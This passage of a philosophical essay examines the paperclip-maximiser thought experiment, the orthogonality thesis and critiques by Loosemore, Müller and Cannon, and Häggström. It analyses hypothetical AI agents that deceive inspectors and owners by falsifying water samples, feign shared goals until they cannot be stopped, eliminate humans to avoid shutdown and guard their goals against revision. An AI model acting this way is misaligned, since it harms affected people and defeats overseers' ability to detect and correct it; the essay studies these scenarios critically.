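Zador objected that killing people is risky because other people retaliate, and might even build robots solely to protect humans from other robots. If the coffee robot were too powerful for anyone to stop, he added, it would have endless ways to stay on without killing anybody, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that pressing the button was optimal in the problem as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things people are trying to avoid.

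Zador's first point is the most practical form of the competence objection. Suppose pressing the button carries a 2 per cent chance that somebody stops the robot before it delivers the coffee. Pressing would then give it a 98 per cent chance of success, compared with 99 per cent if it doesn't press, so a competent robot will leave the person alone. An incompetent one that hadn't thought about the neighbours would press. But neither robot gives any weight to the person's death, so if the chance of being stopped fell to half of 1 per cent, the competent robot would press the button too.

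LeCun thought the builders in the story were the stupid ones, because they could design a superintelligent machine but would give it a moronic objective with no safeguards. He compared this to building cars without brakes. He wanted builders to put safeguard terms in the objective and to be able to add more when the machine did harm that nobody had foreseen. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, also said that builders should give the robot priorities, so that it could understand that coffee is not worth a human life.

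These proposals are sensible, but they support Russell on one point. A very competent machine would need no safeguard terms if competence alone restrained it. LeCun's confidence rests on what builders would put into the machine's objective, and he said himself that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives. Russell had described a machine whose only reward was coffee, and he thought engineers build machines like that all the time.

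### Buying wire, borrowing money, paying people

At a 2021 workshop, Mitchell tentatively suggested that intelligence involves a model of oneself and one's surroundings that can run as a simulation and generate predictions, according to the report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*. An agent that is good at business must have a good model of whatever its business depends on, but how much harm that model would reveal depends on the work the agent does.

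Pinker quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam on an AI that designs itself a faster chip but then has to get it manufactured, which takes enormous amounts of energy, materials from all over the world, and buildings with airlocks and filters. Paperclips need less, but their supply chain still includes ore, coal, zinc, rolling mills and lorries, all of which people control. The agent has to predict shortages, strikes and visits from inspectors. It can't predict a strike at a rolling mill well without knowing that the men there are exhausted, or that two of them lost fingers in March and the manager blamed them. Its forecast would include those injuries because injured and angry workers stop work.

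Finance depends on what other people believe about the agent. A bank wants to know whether the agent will repay, and an insurer whether its factory will explode. If lenders distrust the agent and charge 9 per cent a year instead of 5 on a loan of £10 million, it pays an extra £400,000 a year, enough to buy wire for 40 million paperclips at a penny each. It also has to know the law and which legal conduct people will still regard as cheating. Before it quietly buys most of the wire on the market and lets its rivals go bankrupt, it needs to predict how their creditors, the competition authority and its own bank will react.

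Managing people takes still more understanding. Suppose the agent pays its staff a bonus for every paperclip. Some will make flimsy ones or overstate their count. A good manager expects this because she knows the difference between what a scheme rewards and what it is meant to achieve. An agent that handled incentives well would understand that difference too, so it would almost certainly notice that "as many paperclips as possible" was a poor statement of what its owners wanted.

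In a negotiation, the agent may need to know how much its plan would hurt somebody. Suppose it wants a farm beside the factory. The land is worth £600,000, but the farmer refuses £700,000 because his father planted the orchard and he expects to die there. To find an offer he will accept, the agent has to estimate what losing the farm would mean to him. With a good estimate, it might offer £900,000 and promise to leave the orchard standing. It might also work out which threat would frighten him most. Both plans require the same knowledge of the farmer, and a maximiser would choose whichever led to more paperclips.

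A machine ignorant of all this would soon have no suppliers, credit or staff. But even a brilliant system might have gaps that get it into trouble. Mitchell points out in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that systems which outdo people on advanced mathematics sometimes fail at elementary-school problems, or answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with it in another. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) starts from the critics' assumption that if a human can see that a choice is bad, a system at or above the human level ought to see it too. It then argues that even a superintelligent agent could make obvious mistakes in special situations, and looks for clues to these mistakes in the paradoxes that stump people.

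A paperclip maximiser could trade steel superbly and still fail to understand something simple. But if it misjudged whether its workers would walk out, it would lose paperclips each time and have a strong reason to find out why it was wrong. Gaps in its understanding would be more likely to last where they didn't reduce the number of paperclips it made.

### Harms that cost no paperclips

The reason is visible in the agent's own arithmetic. For any plan,

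expected paperclips = D − (p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + …)

D is the number of paperclips the plan would yield if none of its side effects hindered the agent. Each p is the probability of a particular side effect, and the c beside it is the number of paperclips the agent would lose if it happened, through strikes, fines, more expensive loans or protests. If an agent gets p wrong where c is large, it will choose bad plans. Where c is zero, p doesn't affect the total, so an agent that has never considered the harm will choose as well, by its own standard, as one that has predicted it in full.

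The agent can also use the formula to decide when a possible harm is worth investigating. Suppose a survey of the ground under the factory costs £50,000. There is a one in ten chance that a tank is leaking, which would lead to a lawsuit costing £2 million unless the agent spent £200,000 on a repair. If the agent does nothing, its expected loss is a tenth of £2 million, or £200,000. If it orders the survey and repairs the tank only when necessary, it expects to spend £50,000 plus a tenth of £200,000, or £70,000 in all, so it orders the survey. If nobody could ever trace a leak to the factory, the agent wouldn't order the survey, because the result could not change its plan and the £50,000 would buy wire for five million paperclips. A decent owner might still pay for the survey to find out whether he was poisoning his neighbours.

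A competent agent therefore has to foresee the side effects that will affect its goal. It may never look for harms that affect its goal only much later, that are spread thinly over many people, or that fall on people who can't respond.

An impatient agent might have too little reason to investigate a harm that takes decades to appear. For example, its factory might bury zinc sludge in drums that will rust through in 40 years, and the clean-up would then reduce its output by a million paperclips. If the agent values each year's paperclips at 90 per cent of the previous year's, it counts that loss today as 0.9⁴⁰ × 1,000,000, or about 14,800 paperclips, which may be fewer than it would lose by studying the drums. An agent that didn't mind when its paperclips were made would count the whole million, and would have good reason to learn how fast the drums rust.

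Dust from the steel furnaces could do diffuse harm. If it raised the yearly risk of death for each of a million people by one in 100,000, the dust would kill about ten of them a year. Their families could not tell these deaths from the many others in the city, so nobody would sue.

Some victims may know who is harming them but be unable to stop it. Suppose the cheapest wire comes from a supplier that empties its acid into a river that a village downstream drinks from. The villagers buy no paperclips, have no lawyer and live under a government that wants the supplier's taxes. The agent has to predict the supplier's prices and delivery times, and it can do that without knowing that the village exists.

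Russell and LeCun discussed harms like these in the 2019 argument, and they agreed more than their tone suggested. Russell compared them to economists' externalities, which he described as things that an objective leaves out and that a system damages when it optimises that objective. Governments can measure pollution fairly easily and tax it, unless the polluter is too powerful. Russell thought it much harder to put a price on the damage a system does by manipulating what people believe and want. LeCun said that laws, by threatening punishment, give people a reason not to steal even when their own values don't. In terms of the formula, a law against dumping acid raises c, so the agent that ignored the village now has to find out where the river goes.

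Laws do this only if somebody can enforce them. An agent that could bribe the inspector or outfight the police would have a lower c for almost everything it did. As it grew more powerful, its success would therefore depend less and less on foreseeing how people might suffer. But it would have had to understand people thoroughly to become so powerful, and it would be unlikely to forget what it had learned.

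The superintelligence in Bostrom's story would probably foresee most of the slow and diffuse harms too. It would know enough chemistry and medicine to predict what zinc sludge does to drinking water without paying for a survey. A less capable agent managing one factory could easily miss such harms for years.

### Understanding people without caring about them

The competence objection succeeds against a machine that ruins the world because it doesn't notice what it is doing, but the machine Bostrom describes notices a great deal. IFLScience's *How An AI Asked To Produce Paperclips Could End Up Wiping Out Humanity* quotes him telling HuffPost in 2014 that the AI would quickly realise it would be better off with no humans, because they might decide to switch it off. That is quite a reasonable prediction about people. The AI's understanding of people gives it a motive to get rid of them, and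 its actions would still "pay no heed to human welfare". AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* likewise says that the disaster in another version of the story is not caused by a malfunction.

Bostrom's book has a similar line: "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." Commenters on *Varieties of Doom*, a LessWrong essay, are still arguing about what he meant by it.

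Pinker gives no reason why a machine like this would count the harm against its plan, since he insists that intelligence and motivation are separate. Mitchell does, because she says general intelligence requires values as well as common sense and social judgement. An agent would need common sense and social judgement to buy wire, borrow money and pay people, but none of that work requires it to care what happens to the farmer or the village.

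Her evidence for the third comes from human beings, and it has some weight. Children learn what hurts other people while they depend on those people for food and affection, and most of them come to care about what they have learned to recognise. But a person can recognise what hurts others without caring about it. A swindler who courts lonely widows may understand loneliness better than their own children do, and use that understanding to empty their bank accounts. Mitchell could fairly reply that even the swindler has other attachments, perhaps to a brother or a dog, and that no human being has ever cared about only one thing. That makes a machine with a single value look strange, and perhaps unlikely if machines have to acquire their goals through something like a human upbringing, but it doesn't show that such a machine would be bad at business.

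## If it knows what people meant, why would it not do that?

An agent that could run a paperclip business would almost certainly know that its owners didn't want anyone poisoned. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom accepts this but denies that the knowledge would prevent the harm. In one of his examples, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and it decides to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The AI may understand that the programmers didn't mean this. But its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant, so it cares about what they meant only as a means to that goal. It might, for example, work out what they meant so that it could pretend to want the same thing until they could no longer stop it.

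In 2013 Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, gave this reply its best-known wording, "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He meant that a superintelligence could understand a wish and still have a different goal. He imagined a man who overlooks this possibility. The man wishes for his values to be fulfilled and finds himself in a heap of ashes. He concludes that the disaster is impossible, because a superintelligence can't have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to help, and nobody built it to hate him.

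### A factory with three plans

An agent can know a great deal about people and be unmoved by it if it chooses by a rule like this:

score(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

P(outcome | plan) is the probability the agent gives to an outcome if it follows the plan, and U(outcome) is how much that outcome counts towards its goal. For each plan, the agent multiplies the two for every possible outcome and adds up the results (the Σ). It then picks the plan with the highest total. Everything it knows about chemistry, law and people goes into P, so learning something new changes P but not U. What its owners meant by "as many paperclips as possible" is another fact about the world, like the price of zinc, so it goes into P too.

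For the paperclip maximiser, U is the number of paperclips. Suppose it has three plans for its factory. The clean plan yields 100 paperclips. The dirty plan saves money by poisoning a river and yields 130, but there is a 40 per cent chance that the authorities find out and close the factory before it makes any. The third plan is to poison the river and falsify the water samples. Falsifying them costs money, so this plan yields only 120, but it cuts the chance of closure to 5 per cent. Both dirty plans do 20 units of harm whether or not the factory closes, because the poison enters the river before any inspection.

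| Plan | Paperclips if the factory stays open | Chance of closure | Expected paperclips | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Dirty | 130 | 40% | 78 | 20 |
| Dirty, with concealment | 120 | 5% | 114 | 20 |

The maximiser conceals. It falsifies the samples because it has predicted that people would object.

An agent that understood people less well would do less damage here. If it couldn't work out how to deceive an inspector, it would have to choose between 100 paperclips from a clean factory and 78 from a polluting one, so it would run the clean one. Knowing what the owners meant can also make the agent more harmful. Suppose some of the 40 per cent comes from the owners, who would shut the factory if they heard about the river. The agent can only work out what to hide from them if it knows they never meant it to poison anyone.

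Either of two changes would make the agent choose the clean plan. The first is a higher chance of getting caught. If the authorities see through the concealment with probability p, the concealed plan is worth 120 × (1 − p), which falls below 100 once p is more than one sixth, or about 17 per cent. The second is a goal that includes the harm. If each unit of harm counts as w paperclips, the concealed plan scores 114 − 20w, and the clean plan wins once w is more than 0.7. An agent that measured the poison exactly but gave it no weight would still choose the concealed plan, and so would one that counted each unit of harm as half a paperclip, by 104 to 100.

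The risk of getting caught and concern for the victims can also combine to deter the agent. With a 10 per cent chance of closure, the concealed plan is worth 108 paperclips before the agent counts the harm, and a w of just over 0.4 is enough to keep the factory clean. An observer of a clean factory therefore can't tell how much of the agent's good behaviour comes from concern and how much from the inspectors. The difference would appear only when the agent found a better way to hide the harm.

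### Loosemore's charge of incoherence

The rule separates predictions from goals because somebody wrote it that way, and an intelligent machine needn't follow such a rule. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, went further and argued that a machine which followed its goal to disaster despite knowing what people meant would be logically incoherent. His main example, taken from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, is a superintelligence whose goal is to maximise human pleasure and which puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure.

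As Loosemore points out, this machine would know that abstract concepts have fuzzy boundaries, that its probabilities could be wrong, and that it sometimes has to cut short a search that might have led to a different conclusion. Its programmers then tell it that the drip conflicts with their intentions and is a perfect example of a design error. The disaster happens only if the machine answers that it doesn't care. Loosemore says it would give that answer only if it had a built-in Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, which prevents it from considering that its reasoning has led to a foolish conclusion. But this doctrine would contradict what the machine knows about its own fallibility. He doesn't believe any coherent system could function with that contradiction, and he expects the machine to notice the problem and redesign itself.

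Loosemore also suggests that the machine would turn itself into a design he calls swarm relaxation. In this design, a very large number of small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, so no single goal statement can make the whole system go wrong. He remarks that nobody has built a logic-based machine with general human abilities, while about seven billion people already have the other kind of intelligence. That is a good reason to be cautious about claims of what future machines "will" do. Language models are also closer to the design he preferred, since nobody writes their goals into them as a formula.

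The charge of contradiction is harder to defend. In the forum discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, the opening reply is that the doctrine concerns beliefs, while the danger comes from goals. The machine would listen to the protests, understand them and change its beliefs, even learning that people are very unhappy in the seconds before the drip goes in. None of this would change its plan, because an agent acts on its goals and the beliefs relevant to them. Another commenter proposed "goal infallibility" as a more accurate name. If the machine's goal were to make everyone's brain chemistry resemble a recorded sample, it could take advice on how to do that, but nothing anyone said about true happiness would count as such advice.

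This seems right. An agent can believe without contradiction that its programmers wanted one thing and that it will do another, unless its goal is to do what they wanted. The programmers wrote "happiness" in their notes, but they gave the machine only a formula that they hoped would capture it.

Loosemore answered in the same discussion that the doctrine was just his shorthand for a machine that knows its programming is bad, knows how catastrophic the result will be, and has to carry on regardless. Somebody objected that his essay had instead described a machine that acts foolishly because it thinks it is right. Loosemore replied that he had meant something close to a machine that sees its mistake and goes ahead, and that he saw no substantial difference between the two descriptions. He also conceded that certain planning mechanisms would produce the crazy behaviour in the scenarios. He wasn't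 worried about them, because a machine that behaved like that all through its development would never learn enough to outwit anybody.

This argument is better than the one about contradiction because it concerns the machines people would end up with. But it works only if the craziness shows early, and in the factory it doesn't. An agent that can't yet fool an inspector runs a clean plant, so its developers have good reason to be pleased with it. Loosemore quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky describes the same pattern, with an AI that "appears to work fine during development" and turns catastrophic once it is smarter than its programmers.

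Experience wouldn't necessarily correct such an agent either, because poisoning a village doesn't reduce the number of paperclips it makes. Bensinger made a similar point about training. He wrote that it is easy to put a machine in a loop that rewards it for getting cleverer, but hard to build one that rewards it for better answers to moral questions. Loosemore could still say that developers would look for problems, and that an agent that cared only about paperclips would have to pass many tests without revealing this.

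### A fixed formula, or "do what we mean"

If the machine is so good at working out what people mean, its builders could make that its goal. Bostrom raised this possibility in 2003, when he suggested that a superintelligence could help people work out what they really intended. But he warned that even if people could leave many decisions to the machine, they would still need to build it carefully, because so much would depend on the top goal it started with.

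Suppose the factory agent's goal is instead to do what its owner meant, and it isn't certain what that was. It thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she wanted paperclips whatever the harm. The concealed plan is worth 114 if she did and nothing if she didn't, so its expected value is 11.4. The clean plan is worth 100 either way, so the agent chooses it. It would choose the concealed plan only if it were more than about 88 per cent sure that she didn't mind about the river.

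It would also have a reason to ask. If it asked first and then followed the better plan, it could expect 0.1 × 114 + 0.9 × 100 = 101.4 paperclips. That is 1.4 more than it could expect without asking, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces output by less than that. Unlike the paperclip maximiser, which used its knowledge of people to decide what to hide, this agent uses that knowledge to decide what to do.

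But such an agent is only as decent as the person whose intentions it follows. If its owner is willing to poison a river for 14 more paperclips, the agent will poison it. Telling a machine to "do what we mean" protects people from its misreading of orders, but the village is safe only if somebody who gives the orders cares about it.

Bensinger's main objection to leaving the problem to the machine was that its builders have to set the goal while it is still too simple to understand an instruction like "do what we mean". They can't consult the finished superintelligence about how to build it, so they would have to code their own account of meaning. If that account were slightly wrong, the mature machine would understand the mistake but have no reason to correct it. Bostrom's book describes the same difficulty from the programmer's side. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness,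 so a programmer would ultimately have to define it in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of computer memory.

That part of the objection is out of date. Developers now train a language model on a huge amount of human writing before they train it to carry out tasks, so it already has a fairly good grasp of "happiness" and "don't poison anyone" when the later training begins. That is early enough for the understanding to be useful, but it doesn't settle whether training turns the understanding into a motive.

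The machine also needs a signal that it has got the meaning right, and the obvious one is its programmers' approval. Yudkowsky argued that a machine that maximised its programmers' satisfaction with its code might achieve more by rewiring their brains than by improving the code. Loosemore found this absurd. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of his paper, he wrote that if the machine has to check with its programmers before it acts, it would have to check before it rewired their brains, and they would say no. He accused Yudkowsky of covertly assuming a rule that efficiency overrides everything else, when a designer could easily give efficiency a low priority.

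Yudkowsky and Loosemore were describing different machines. Yudkowsky's machine treats approval as a quantity to increase, so a "yes" from a rewired brain counts as much as a sincere one. Loosemore's treats approval as permission it must get before each act. This makes it much safer, but its safety still depends a good deal on who words the question. A paperclip maximiser that needed permission to change suppliers could ask its owner to approve a cheaper wire contract without mentioning the harm to the river.

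A more modest aim may be enough. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the goal should roughly be an AI that follows instructions in safe ways, and the most important motives for this are those that lead it to reject rogue behaviour. Builders who aim for that have more room for error than builders who give a machine a long-term goal and let it reshape the world. In the factory example, an agent that refused to falsify water samples would have to choose between the clean plan's 100 paperclips and the open dirty plan's 78. It would choose the clean plan without caring about the river, at least until it found a way to make more paperclips by poisoning the river without falsifying anything.

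### People who know what evolution selected for

Human beings show that an intelligent agent can know where its goals came from and feel no pressure to change them. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who left more descendants, and as a result people have sexual desire, a fondness for babies and a taste for sugar. Biologists have understood this quite well for more than a century, and hundreds of millions of people use contraception. A biologist who lectures on reproductive success can take contraceptive pills without contradicting herself. If understanding natural selection were enough to make people want as many descendants as possible, far more men would volunteer to donate sperm.

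This counts against Loosemore's argument, because an intelligent agent knows what shaped its desires, acts against it and remains coherent. The case best fits Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story, in which training leaves a machine with a goal that nobody chose. The timing is similar too, since human desires formed long before anyone could understand what had shaped them.

But natural selection has no intentions, so a couple who decide to stop at one child aren't disregarding what anyone meant. An AI's developers can say what they want the machine to do, test whether it does it, and retrain it if it doesn't.

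The comparison with evolution also counts against the paperclip maximiser. Natural selection applied something close to a single criterion for hundreds of millions of years and produced creatures with dozens of goals. The couple who stop at one child may be thinking of their jobs, their health, the size of their flat and the child they already have. Although people are good evidence that an agent can understand a purpose without sharing it, they are no evidence that such an agent would want only one thing.

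### Companies that foresaw the harm

Companies are closer to the maximiser in some respects, because they make forecasts and measure their success by profit. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, *Science*, 2023) checked the projections that scientists at Exxon, and later ExxonMobil, reported between 1977 and 2003. Depending on the test, 63 to 83 per cent of them accurately predicted the warming that followed. The average projection was 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, much the same as those of independent academics and governments. For many of those years, the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was.

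The company also kept looking for oil. It paid almost nothing for the warming its products caused, so a correct forecast of that warming would have barely changed the profit it expected from another oilfield. Its behaviour looks much like the factory's, including the concealment, although ExxonMobil disputes the conclusions its critics draw from the research.

The projections show that people in the company foresaw the harm, but not how much weight anyone there gave it. The scientists who made the forecasts didn't decide how much oil to sell. Some of them may have cared a great deal, and some executives may have sincerely doubted the forecasts. A company can "know" something in the sense that it has a report about it on file. In the paperclip maximiser, by contrast, the same agent predicts the harm and chooses the plan.

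The novelist Charles Stross made a bolder comparison in December 2017, in a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Germany. He called companies slow AIs and likened them to paperclip maximisers. He described Tesla as a battery maximiser, because an electric car is a battery with wheels and seats. Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, drew a similar comparison in BuzzFeed News the same month. He thought that the people who run companies can presumably reflect on what they are doing, but that capitalism doesn't reward them for it.

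This works well as satire, and it is right that an organisation can predict harm and give it very little weight. But people do a company's thinking, as Chiang concedes. The chemist may take the real water samples to a newspaper, the accountant may refuse to sign, and the manager who would get a bonus from the dirty plan may have a sister who lives downstream. These people have values that aren't among the company's objectives, so w is seldom zero even in a firm whose stated aim is profit.

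Most firms are also far from maximising anything. They set targets, and often relax when they have met them. A firm that makes paperclips needs people to buy them. If it kept making paperclips that nobody wanted, it would go bankrupt long before it used up the metal in the Earth's crust.

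## Would so capable an agent give up so pointless a goal?

An agent that ignores what its owners meant might still decide that paperclips aren't worth having, just as a woman who has collected beer mats for twenty years may one day wonder why she bothered. If greater intelligence made such doubts more likely, a paperclip maximiser might lose interest in paperclips before it could do much damage.

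### Possible, buildable or likely

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with minds possible at nearly any point on it. A few points are presumably out of reach, since a highly intelligent agent whose goal was to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. This weak form of the orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that people might still find it hard to give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing, even if they knew how to make it intelligent.

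Stronger claims are often called the orthogonality thesis too. One is that a superintelligence with any given goal would be about as easy to build as one with any other. Another is that a superintelligence will probably have goals unconnected with human welfare. Neither follows from the weak form, which is only about what combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses writers on AI risk of defending the weak claim and then relying on a stronger one, which makes hostile AI seem more likely than they have shown it to be. The post does not dispute Bostrom's more modest argument. He pointed out that members of an intelligent social species might feel loyal to their group, resent free-riders and worry about their reputations, while an artificial mind needn't care about any of these for their own sake.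 This is a good reason to doubt that an AI is bound to be moral, but it gives little support to the claim that an AI will be hostile.

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defended a position between the weak form and the strongest in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He argued first that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist, both as mathematical ideals and as physical machines. He then argued that people able to build an AI of human ability could give it any of a very wide range of goals, and could do the same with any superintelligence they went on to build. If he is right, people could infer very little about whether an AI is moral from its extreme intelligence, and would still have to find out what its goals were.

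In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) relate the thesis to David Hume's argument that reason is the slave of passion and that no passion can be rationally derived. A thirsty man can use reason to work out that there is water in the well, but he walks there because he is thirsty. Everitt, Lea and Hutter conclude that good goals won't emerge automatically as a system gets smarter.

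Bostrom thinks Hume's view supports the thesis but isn't essential to it. Even if some beliefs could motivate an agent without any desire, the agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them.

Whether the maximiser is making a mistake depends on what counts as a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* discusses a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and who knows that pressing a certain button will start it. He ought to intend to press the button if reasons are based on desires, but presumably not if they are based on what is valuable. On either theory, intending to press it fits his desire, which gives him a kind of coherence. Similarly, someone may be right that the paperclip maximiser's goal is pointless without having found any error in its planning.

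### Clever enough to take over, too narrow to reflect

The sharpest academic version of the opposing view comes from Müller and Cannon, two philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they write that the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true if read charitably, but that the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses.

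They argue that a machine would need general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human abilities and more, to escape human control. People can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, so such a machine could too. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. Chess computers, for example, all have the same goal but vary enormously in this skill. If the two premises are about different kinds of intelligence, no conclusion follows from combining them. Saying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence doesn't help, because the thesis would then hold for only part of the machine's intelligence.

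Müller and Cannon develop the point with the idea of a frame, the range of things an agent treats as relevant to its problem. A chess program's frame is limited to the board. It could threaten people only if its frame widened to include things like its electricity supply or the psychology of its opponents. A human player can also widen the frame. She may notice that her opponent is a small child and let him win, or leave the game because something more important has come up. It seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon that a machine able to think its way from chess to killing everybody would stop before asking whether winning at chess mattered.

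Keeping its goal looks less arbitrary for a paperclip maximiser. When it moves from the price of wire to planning law and then to the mayor's ambitions, it is looking further afield for ways to make paperclips. A woman who gives up winning at chess against a child is different, because she already cared about something else. Before the game began, she wanted him to enjoy himself.

Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. They list thoughts that believers in the risk argument allow it to have and thoughts that believers seem to deny it. The second group includes the thought that stabbing a human hurts and should therefore be avoided, other things being equal. A machine that deals with people would certainly know that stabbing hurts. The two sides disagree about whether it would conclude that it should therefore avoid stabbing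 people.

### Four ways to keep a goal

Müller and Cannon consider four explanations of why a superintelligence might keep a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to reflect but not do so, reflect but never revise them, or revise them but fail to act on the new ones. They object that all four conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly.

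Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do whatever people can. He rejects the suggestion that it might revise its goals without acting on the new ones, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

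He is less sure how often it would reflect on its goals. It would think constantly about its instrumental goals, because choosing them well is a large part of intelligence, but he leaves open whether it would reconsider its final goal. People reconsider their final goals more than other animals do, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do so even more, but he calls this a wild extrapolation and thinks the answer may depend on how people design the machine.

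So the disagreement is over whether reflection would lead the machine to change its goal. Häggström thinks it rarely or never would, outside some special situations, because a paperclip maximiser would judge any proposed new goal by how many paperclips would result from adopting it.

Häggström also has an answer to the list of missing thoughts. Calling a thought accessible to an agent can mean that the agent can consider it or, more strongly, that the agent can conclude it is true. A superintelligence could consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but greater intelligence would make it less likely to believe it. Häggström says the same of the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. To an agent that wants only to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the thought is false, and a very intelligent agent would avoid believing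 it.

This works only if words like "better" and "negative utility" get their meaning from the agent's own goal. Müller and Cannon could reply that killing everybody is bad whatever the agent wants, and that the machine would be failing to recognise a truth. Häggström accepts that this possibility threatens his argument.

Even if Müller and Cannon are right, they have shown only that the standard argument for extinction fails. An AI able to take over the world would also be able to reconsider its goal of making paperclips, but it might not, or it might choose another goal just as bad for people. Müller and Cannon themselves say that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

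### Discovering a moral truth and acting on it

A moral realist believes that some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants. The realist case for expecting a superintelligence to be safe adds that a sufficiently good reasoner would discover these moral truths, much as it would discover truths of mathematics, and that anyone who really knows an act is wrong has a motive not to do it. On this view, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would find out that killing people for paperclips is wrong and stop wanting to do it.

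Müller and Cannon trace this connection between reason and motive to Immanuel Kant, who held that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. Häggström calls the full position the Moral Realism Tall Order, because it requires that moral truths exist, that every sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that every such agent is compelled to obey them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Someone who gave each claim an even chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of all three at one in eight.

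Opponents of this argument reject different steps. Häggström is highly sceptical that moral truths exist in the realist's sense. A follower of Hume can accept that they exist and that the machine would discover them, but deny that the discovery would change its goals. On this view, the maximiser could know that it was doing wrong and use that knowledge only to predict people's behaviour, such as how a jury would vote. Müller and Cannon question whether an agent could have moral insight without any motive to act on it, and they think anyone who relies on that possibility needs to argue for it.

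The realist needs moral discovery to give the agent a motive strong enough to outweigh its goal. People often know that they ought to visit a lonely uncle, feel some inclination to go, and still stay at home. In the factory example, an agent that counted each unit of harm as half a paperclip still chose to poison the river and conceal it. If a moral discovery gave the maximiser only that much concern, the village would be no better off. In Häggström's version, the discovery compels the agent to act morally. This avoids the problem, but it is also the hardest part of his version to believe.

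Müller and Cannon note that one could also defend the orthogonality thesis by saying that no goal is better than any other, so the machine has nothing to reflect on. They argue that anyone who says this could call extinction a risk only by their own ethics, and could not discuss the matter with people who disagreed. Häggström calls that a straw man. He doubts moral realism and still discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily.

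If the realist's argument succeeded in full, no superintelligence could remain a paperclip maximiser, unless turning the world into paperclips happened to be morally right. A less intelligent AI might still do great harm before it learned enough to stop. And the true morality might be bad for people. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about what would follow if maximising pleasure were morally right. An AI that acted on this would have strong reason to turn all matter into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very far from that arrangement, so it would kill us all. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the AI would leave the Milky Way to people.

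Armstrong suggested to Häggström that orthogonality and the Tall Order are two ends of a range. If an AI's final goal can shift until it settles, then under orthogonality it could settle on almost any goal, and under the Tall Order on only one. There might instead be a few dozen stable goals. The paperclip story would then depend on whether making paperclips was one of them, which nobody has shown either way.

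### Why a maximiser would guard its goal

Bostrom argues that nearly any agent would find it useful to keep its final goal unchanged, and Häggström explains why this holds for the paperclip maximiser. Suppose the maximiser considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard at that point is how many paperclips each would produce, so it doesn't switch.

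*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a comment on work by the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, puts the argument more generally. An agent fixated on maximising some function would never choose an action that it predicted would alter that function, even if it had the means to carry it out.

"Never" is slightly too strong. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, captures the maximiser and gives it an ultimatum. If it refuses to adopt the same goal, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it can find. If it agrees, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, a mountain in northern Sweden. The maximiser rewrites its goal at once. It gives up wanting paperclips because that is now the best way to get them. (Häggström notes that functional decision theory, a newer and disputed account of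 rational choice, would probably tell it to resist this sort of blackmail.)

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why so intelligent an agent couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that an agent that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This is true by definition, but it doesn't show that an agent with a permanently fixed goal could exist, and Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular. If the Tall Order held, no such agent could exist at superhuman levels of intelligence.

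The argument is much weaker for agents with several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a related point about self-preservation, that what helps an agent achieve one goal may not help it achieve its goals taken together. A smoker may want to lose his craving for cigarettes because he also wants to see his grandchildren grow up. The collector lost interest in beer mats because she had come to want the money or the attic space. People usually judge a goal by their other goals, which may explain much of the human reflection that Müller and Cannon rely on, but a paperclip maximiser has no other goal to judge by.

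### The timing problem

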